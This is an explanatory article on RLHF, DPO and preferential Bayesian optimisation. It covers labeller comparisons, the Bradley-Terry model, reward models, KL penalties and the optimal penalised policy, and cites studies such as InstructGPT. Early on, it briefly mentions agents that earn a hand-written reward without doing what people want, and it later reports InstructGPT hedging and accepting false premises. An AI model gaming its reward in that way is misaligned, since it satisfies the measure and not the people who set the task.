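# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation as human-in-the-loop optimisation

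## Optimising something that only people can judge

Human-in-the-loop optimisation searches for a good design, setting or behaviour when the only way to measure quality is to ask a person. Someone may know at once which of two summaries reads better, or which of two car rides is smoother, without having a formula for either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) apply this idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Preferential Bayesian optimisation applies it to robots, designs and devices, where a single trial may take minutes and the number of questions must be small. All of these methods learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two options.

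### The loop

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) introduces the subject with the example of car suspension. Nobody can write ride comfort down as a cost function, but a passenger can easily tell which of two settings is more comfortable. Suppose an engineer can adjust the stiffness of the springs and the strength of the dampers. The engineer drives the passenger over the same stretch of road twice, with different settings, and the passenger chooses the more comfortable ride. A program then updates a model of the passenger's preferences, which estimates comfort for every possible setting, including those nobody has driven. If the passenger chose the softer ride, the estimate rises for that setting and for others near it. The program uses the updated model to pick the next pair to drive, and the process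 repeats until the estimates settle or the passenger wants to stop.

Engineers call the learned stand-in for the passenger a surrogate model, and the rule that picks the next pair an acquisition rule. Both are also used when no human judgement is involved. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with no person in it. In its example, a cart has to balance a pole while moving to new positions. After each run, a program computes a cost from the tracking errors and the control effort and feeds it to the surrogate model. There is no such ready-made number for comfort. An engineer could invent one, such as the average vertical acceleration of the seat, but the best setting by that measure might be one that passengers dislike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike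 and colleagues, 2017) raises this worry about robots that clean tables or scramble eggs, where a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying anyone.

Their own system replaced the hand-written reward with a loop of three processes that ran at the same time. A policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, tried actions in a simulator. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The program fitted a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, to all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy trained to raise that score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour.

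For a language model, the options are two responses to the same prompt, and the policy is the language model itself. A labeller, who is a person or sometimes another model, compares the two responses. The preferred one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning by the human's role in defining the objective and continuing to refine it, rather than fixing it in advance. In practice, the human feedback is often not ongoing. Developers may use offline training, where they collect one fixed set of comparisons and train on it, or online training, where they keep collecting new comparisons of the current policy's own responses. The choice can greatly affect what the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons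 only at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any.

### Why ask for comparisons and not for marks out of ten

In principle, a score carries more information than a comparison. A score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit, and two scores can be turned into a comparison afterwards by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets.

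| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
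| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results had no true answer, so "error" there means the rate at which participants disagreed with one another. Comparing gave a lower error rate than scoring every time, though only slightly lower for the taglines. Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two things directly, rather than by scoring each and subtracting, and that this mental process is less noisy. Comparing also avoids the problem of calibration, since one judge may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same judge may grow stricter over an afternoon.

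Newer work also found that experts agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 specialists judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, so neither the judges nor the paintings could explain a difference. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from marks out of five. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a much smaller trial, with eight participants, in which comparing captions was faster and more consistent than rating them.

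The same seems to hold for text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people for absolute scores, but found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores for training. Christiano and colleagues found that even when the scores came from the simulator and were perfect, learning from comparisons worked much better on robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

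Comparisons have drawbacks. The preferred answer may still be bad, since a labeller can prefer one of two wrong answers without thinking it right. To put their paintings on a meaningful scale, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back ratings, using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which concerns language models acting as judges, warns that comparing two responses side by side magnifies unimportant differences in tone or style, and that the resulting preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can cost less than a comparison, and that comparisons become worthwhile once only a few strong candidates remain and their order is uncertain.

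The case for comparisons is therefore empirical and depends on the task. Shah and colleagues proved that the error in the final estimates shrinks at the same rate under both methods as the number of answers grows, so the choice depends on how noisy each method's answers are. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers to see which is noisier. Judgements as loose as "which reply is more helpful" have no known answers to test against, and developers have mostly relied on the general finding.

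### What a language model is, for this purpose

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and it writes an answer by drawing one from that distribution.

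Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which is a different goal from being useful. A web page that contains a question may well continue with five more questions, so a model trained to continue web pages may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that adjusts the same network for a particular purpose. It can use example answers for the model to imitate, or comparisons between responses. Training on comparisons aims to make the model more likely to produce the kind of response that labellers choose and less likely to produce the kind they reject.

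### From comparisons to scores

To train on comparisons one needs a link between wins and scores. Nearly all the work on language models uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every option has a hidden score, and that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

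The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 3 and another scores 2, the exponentials of their scores are about 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing 20.1 by the sum of the two gives 0.73, so labellers should prefer the first response 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the formula in reverse. If labellers prefer A in 73 cases out of 100, the odds are 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's score must be about 1 higher than B's. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings use the same principle, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting how often the stronger one wins.

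Adding 100 to both scores makes them 103 and 102, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. In the first form of the formula, adding a constant c multiplies the top and the bottom by exp(c), which cancels. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, however many are collected, and a score of 5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by convention, shifting and scaling their reward model's output so that the starting model's responses had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1.

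The constant can differ between prompts. Labellers compare responses to one prompt at a time, so raising the scores of all the answers to a single prompt by the same amount doesn't change any prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and their method depends on the constant cancelling out.

The model makes a strong assumption about people. Under it, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time, so the circular preferences mentioned above cannot occur. It also predicts that labellers almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide enough, but tired people still do. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, so that no predicted win rate could exceed 95%.

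### Measuring how far a model has moved

A reward model is trained on labellers' verdicts about certain kinds of response, and its scores become unreliable for responses unlike those. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving too far from the reference model, which is the fixed model it started from. They usually measure this distance with the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. This compares each response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model by taking the logarithm of their ratio, then averages these logarithms over the responses the policy produces.

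A case with two possible responses is enough to see how it behaves. Let the reference model give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and let training move the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

Had the policy stayed at 0.5 and 0.5, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence. A small move to 0.6 and 0.4 costs only 0.02. The starting point matters as well as the size of the move. Raising "yes" from 0.5 to 0.99 costs 0.64, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.5, an equal step of 0.49, costs 1.61, because the policy now often gives an answer that the reference model hardly ever gave. An answer to which the reference model gave no probability at all would carry an infinite penalty. (The measure is not symmetric: swap the two models in the first example and 0.37 becomes 0.51, which is why mathematicians avoid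 the word "distance".)

RLHF trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus beta times this divergence, where the developer sets beta. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while their labellers judged only its style.

### Two lines of descent

The methods grew up in two research communities, one concerned with optimising expensive experiments and the other with reinforcement learning.

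*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) showed how to infer a hidden preference function, and the uncertainty about it, from pairwise choices, but left the selection of informative questions to future work. Brochu's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Bayesian optimization* (2010), took up that problem to help artists find settings for graphics and animation by choosing among examples. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named the field and introduced acquisition rules for picking both options in each comparison, or "duel".

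The second line goes back to 2011, when, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, for tasks such as summarising news articles. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed it into a general method for training assistants and called the result InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

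RLHF and preferential Bayesian optimisation were never entirely separate. Christiano and colleagues cite Brochu's work on animation as a predecessor, and they too tried to pick informative pairs. They showed people the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Eight years later, Cercola and colleagues used an acquisition rule from preferential Bayesian optimisation to choose the pairs in RLHF.

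## Collecting the comparisons

Before anyone can compare two responses, a developer has to decide where the prompts come from, which models answer them, who judges the answers and what those judges are told to value. Ouyang and colleagues documented these decisions in detail for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3.

### Prompts and responses

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who tried early versions of it on a public web page, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Customers rarely gave instructions to plain GPT-3, so labellers wrote the prompts for the first version. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

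| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers to imitate | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning (no labels) | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training set. They put each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so a model could not score well by learning one customer's habits.

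Most of the responses came from models trained only to imitate example answers, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Two responses from the same model are often close in quality. Ziegler and colleagues point out that such pairs have no clear right answer, and that even labellers who understand the task in the same way disagree about them.

### Labellers and their instructions

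OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to delicate prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, so the test partly selected people who thought like them. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the labellers' preferences and their own, not to human values in general.

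The instructions for InstructGPT's labellers changed during the project. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, so the two sets of judgements measured different things. The researchers also suspect that they unintentionally taught the model to hedge by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately.

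Written instructions do not guarantee that labellers and researchers will judge responses the same way. Ziegler and colleagues gave their contractors instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but the researchers and contractors picked the same response only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Guessing would give 25% on either task. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained the labellers on the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

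### Pairs, rankings and ties

InstructGPT's labellers saw four to nine responses to each prompt. They rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all. The researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped tied pairs before training.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, because each response can be paired with K−1 others and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. If a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, the ranking gives six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Nine responses give 36.

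The six pairwise comparisons obtained by ranking four responses are not independent. If the labeller puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C. There are only 24 ways to rank four responses without ties, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with 6 bits for six separate comparisons. For nine responses, the figures are 18.5 and 36 bits. The comparisons can also share errors, since a labeller who overlooks a false statement in A may get all three of A's comparisons wrong.

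When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight comparisons. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Ranking was still worthwhile, because a labeller who has read nine responses can order them far faster than they could judge 36 fresh pairs.

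Some projects also ask how much better the preferred response is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use stored information about a person, used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. Their "slightly better" choices were so much less consistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a weaker link between strength of preference and consistency in HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judge each pair. When the other labellers agreed on which response was better, a held-out labeller was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to choose it if they preferred it strongly than if they preferred it weakly.

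### Agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, did so 77.3% of the time. This disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a single labeller's choice.

Suppose a fraction p of labellers prefers the more popular response in a pair. Two random labellers agree if both prefer it or neither does, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible model always picks the more popular response, so it matches a random labeller with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% between labellers means that p is 0.836, so the best possible model would match a random labeller about 84% of the time.

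But labellers agree more on some pairs than on others. At the other extreme, they are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement is then 45.2% plus half of 54.8%, which is again 72.6%, but now the best model is also right only 72.6% of the time. The ceiling on accuracy therefore lies between 73% and 84%, and locating it requires several labels per pair. OpenAI mostly collected only one, to save money. Its reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The 72.4% may be close to the best possible.

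A majority vote is a steadier target than one person's choice, but there is also a limit to how well a model can predict it. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated graphic designs. The panels split three to two on 46.6% of pairs. A model that was right whenever at least four designers agreed, and guessed on the rest, would score 76.7%. The researchers regard any result above 78% on their data as suspect and probably a sign that test data has leaked into training. They also give a ceiling of 74.1%, the rate at which a designer sides with the panel's majority. Each designer's own vote counts towards that majority, which inflates the figure so much that even five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69% of the time.

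### Six interfaces compared

In October 2026 Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, published a study, written in 2022, of how the form of the question affects the loop. They compared six interfaces:

- a slider for rating one option;
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed;
- a slider for each of several options;
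- a strict ranking of several options;
- a ranking with ties allowed;
- a hybrid, in which people placed several options on levels running from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties allowed.

All six also let people answer "I don't know". The researchers recruited 635 people online and kept 360 after quality checks, with 30 for each combination of interface and task. Half tuned a program that summarised news articles, and half adjusted the colours of photographs. After four rounds of roughly random settings, a Bayesian optimiser used each person's answers to choose the next settings, for up to 20 rounds per article or photograph.

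People who rated one option at a time needed more rounds than people who compared two. Showing several options made each round longer, but people spent no more time per option than with pairs. In the summarising task, people who had to rank the options without ties answered "I don't know" more often than those who could mark ties.

Ou and colleagues recommend the hybrid when the number of questions is limited, and pairs when decisions must be quick. The evidence for the hybrid is mixed. For photographs, the optimiser's estimate of how much people liked the results was higher with the hybrid than with pairs or either kind of ranking. The researchers claim the same for summaries, but their table of statistics shows a higher estimate for pairs and no significant difference between the hybrid and the rankings. People were about equally satisfied with the hybrid and with pairs in both tasks. The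 study also used different optimisers for ratings, pairs and rankings, so the interface may not explain every difference. Each participant tuned four or five settings to their own taste, which is very different from labelling thousands of responses for other people's use.

### AI labellers

A language model can make comparisons faster and more cheaply than a person, and it can judge text that would distress a human reader. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model then reads a prompt, two responses and one of the principles, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Anthropic used the model's comparisons for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

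People still choose the principles, the prompts and the judge, and decide what should happen when criteria conflict. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used AI judges to assess legal answers on criteria including faithfulness, correctness and completeness, then turned the assessments into preferences with a hierarchical procedure. When the researchers repeated this with four different judges, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed. The choice of judge therefore mattered little, but models can share a mistake, so their agreement does not show that a lawyer would agree.

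AI judges can agree with human experts much less often. Zhu and colleagues gave their design comparisons to six AI judges, which matched the designers' majority between 51% and 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Much of the trouble came from the judges favouring a position. When the researchers swapped the two images, the judges stuck with the same position, and so changed their choice of design, in 44% to 87% of pairs. The judges matched the majority 55% to 66% of the time on pairs where they chose the same design both times. All six were open models with at most 33 billion active parameters, and they were judging images, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would judge text. It is still a reason for developers to test an AI labeller against people on the task at hand.

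### Which comparisons are worth buying

More comparisons do not always make a better model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 5,000 comparisons would help a model to predict a separate set of preferences. They sorted the comparisons into thirds and trained on each third. The lowest third made predictions worse. The highest third made the model very confident about some pairs at the expense of many others, and the middle third worked best. Some comparisons that helped one model harmed another, so a dataset filtered for one model may not suit the next. The researchers also used a score based on the same idea that takes less computation to select 50% to 64% of the data. Training on this selection improved the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all the data.

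Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, studied how preference training reduces a model's general abilities, such as mathematics and coding. They divided a public dataset into fifths by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two responses. Training on the fifth where it favoured one most strongly lowered general test scores by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 points for the fifth where it did so least. Large differences in length between the two responses also harmed general ability.

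They then used these features, along with a measure of how much a comparison's vocabulary overlaps with that of general tests, to select 5% of the data. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained on harmlessness comparisons, the results were:

| Training data | Loss in general ability | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 5.42 points | 8.67 points |
| Random 5% | 1.08 points | 7.00 points |
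| Selected 5% | 0.93 points | 10.82 points |

Most of the protection came from training on less data, since a random 5% of it protected nearly as well. Careful selection mainly improved how well the model learned preferences, measured by how often it gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

Both studies filtered comparisons that someone had already paid for. But before a labeller sees a pair of responses, a developer can measure their difference in length and the starting model's preference between them, and could use these measurements to choose which pairs to have labelled. Another approach is to have people label the pairs on which a reward model is least certain.

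### Checks before training

The first check is whether labellers agree more than they would by chance. Zhu and colleagues also looked for circular preferences in each panel's majority votes. Random choices among four designs would produce a circle for 21% of prompts, and camps with opposing tastes would produce more. The designers' rates were between 6% and 15%, which suggests a weak shared taste with a lot of individual noise.

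Asking labellers some questions more than once helps to explain why they disagree. If they nearly always repeat their own choices but often differ from one another, they may have different values or understand the instructions differently. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the answers are mostly noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports contradictions in two public datasets of ratings. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Among pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Comparisons may be more consistent than ratings, but repeating questions is a useful check on them too.

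Removing inconsistent labellers can change the overall judgements. In one of the datasets, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not establish whether such filtering leads to a better reward model. They also warn that repeated questions cannot catch a labeller who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer did not intend. Detecting this requires asking labellers how they understand the instructions.

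Position bias is easy to test for. If the interface places the responses at random, the one on the left should win about half the time. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, chance rarely moves that figure by more than three points, so 56% would be a clear warning. Showing labellers some pairs again in the opposite order reveals which of them, human or AI, favour one side.

The last check is whether the prompts cover what users will ask. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and the model often replied in English to prompts in other languages. When a prompt contained a false premise, the model tended to answer as if the premise were true. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is because few of its training prompts contained false premises.

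## Training a reward model and then the language model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, and finally they use reinforcement learning to make the language model write responses that the reward model scores highly. Only the second step needs comparisons, so, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, developers can test the reward model on its own and train the language model on prompts for which nobody has judged any responses.

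### Starting from example answers

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, uses prompts paired with answers written by people. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the written answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability. The three-token response in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.09, has a loss of −ln 0.09, or 2.41. An answer that the model was certain to write would have a loss of 0.

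Reinforcement learning can only learn from responses that the policy writes, so it needs a starting model that already writes some decent ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation alone has limits, because the supervised loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym and makes the model imitate poor examples along with good ones. The loss also tracks quality only loosely. When Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over their example answers, the model became worse after the first pass at predicting human answers it had not seen, but its own responses kept improving on both reward model scores and human ratings. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), models that stop at imitation usually do worse than models that go on to reinforcement learning, partly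 because a reward model can lead the policy to better responses than the examples contain.

### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original last layer converts the network's internal representation of the text into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace it with a layer that outputs a single number, r, which scores a complete response to a given prompt. Stiennon and colleagues started the new layer from random values and the rest of the network from their supervised model. Because that model could already represent text, the comparisons only had to train the network to score responses.

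The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable, and using it would have taken far more computing power.

For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The value of σ is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the labeller actually made, so the loss is small when the model expected that choice and large when it did not.

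| r_chosen − r_rejected | Probability given to the labeller's choice | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability in the second column. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score in proportion to this slope. A pair has almost no effect if the model already agrees with the label by a wide margin. The effect is close to its maximum when the model confidently disagrees with the label, even if the labeller made a mistake.

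Comparisons leave the zero point open, so both OpenAI teams shifted the scores after training to make human-written responses average 0.

### Accuracy and calibration

Developers set some comparisons aside to test the reward model. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response people chose. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on this measure. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

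The researchers also checked whether the scores responded to the content of a summary. Labellers made small edits to improve some summaries, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the edited version the higher score 82.8% of the time. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

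The reward models were also less accurate when both summaries came from a policy already trained on human feedback, picking the labellers' choice only 62% of the time. Much of this drop is probably due to the difficulty of the pairs, since researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on similar ones. But these comparisons matter most late in training, when the policy's responses are all fairly good and the reward model has to tell them apart.

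Accuracy does not measure how confident the reward model is. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often labellers make each choice, so that labellers prefer a response about 73% of the time when the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. Multiplying all of a well-calibrated model's scores by 3 does not change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays the same. But a score difference of 1 becomes a difference of 3, and the model now predicts 95% for a response that labellers prefer 73% of the time.

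The loss is higher when the reward model is overconfident. On pairs where labellers choose the better response 73% of the time, a score difference of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, and a difference of 3 gives 0.86, because the larger difference lowers the loss slightly on the 73% but raises it much more on the other 27%. When a model memorises its training data, its training loss keeps falling while its loss on held-out comparisons rises. To limit this overfitting, Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of their comparisons for each reward model and adjusted the training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

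Overconfidence matters for the third step because reinforcement learning weighs the scores against a penalty. Tripling every score has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight, beta, by 3. An overconfident reward model therefore weakens the effect of the penalty at any given beta.

### Picking the best of n

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

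Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. With n = 2 attempts, the user sees B if either attempt produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The user sees C only if both attempts produce it, which has probability 0.2² = 0.04, and sees A with the remaining probability of 0.45. With n = 4, the probability of B rises to 0.76 and that of C falls to 0.002.

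Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They used each measure to pick the best of n summaries and asked people to judge the results. As n increased, the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those picked by the reward models. A developer can run this kind of test before training the language model to see whether a reward model is worth optimising against.

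Best-of-n takes n times as much computation to produce each answer. It also rarely produces responses that the language model hardly ever writes. If B had a probability of 0.001, four attempts would include it 0.4% of the time. One way to avoid the extra computation is to fine-tune the model on its own best responses, so that a single attempt does what n attempts did before. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe one such method, called RAFT, and criticise it for discarding every response except the top one.

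### What reinforcement learning maximises

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, E is the average over prompts and responses, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the supervised model from the first step. The KL divergence is itself an average of logarithms, so developers can charge each response for its own share of the penalty:

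R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Stiennon and colleagues set beta to 0.05, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. Even values this small affect the reward, because the logarithms add up over a response. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the reference model did, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole response is 200 × ln 1.1, or 19.1. At a beta of 0.02, the penalty is 0.38, on a scale where a difference of 1 means a 73% win rate.

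The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for beta, and human raters gave poor marks to policies trained with a beta of 0 or 2. The best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### The best possible policy

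The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the sum, over all possible responses, of

π(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Any reward r(y) can also be written as β ln exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this and combining the logarithms turns the sum into

−β × Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let Z be its total over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

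π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. The probability π* gives each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state this result as a theorem and describe it as the foundation of DPO and similar methods.

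For the three responses above and a beta of 1, the products are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 for A, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 for B and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2 for C. They add up to 3.78, and dividing each by that total gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Halving beta doubles the exponents.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Optimum, beta = 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
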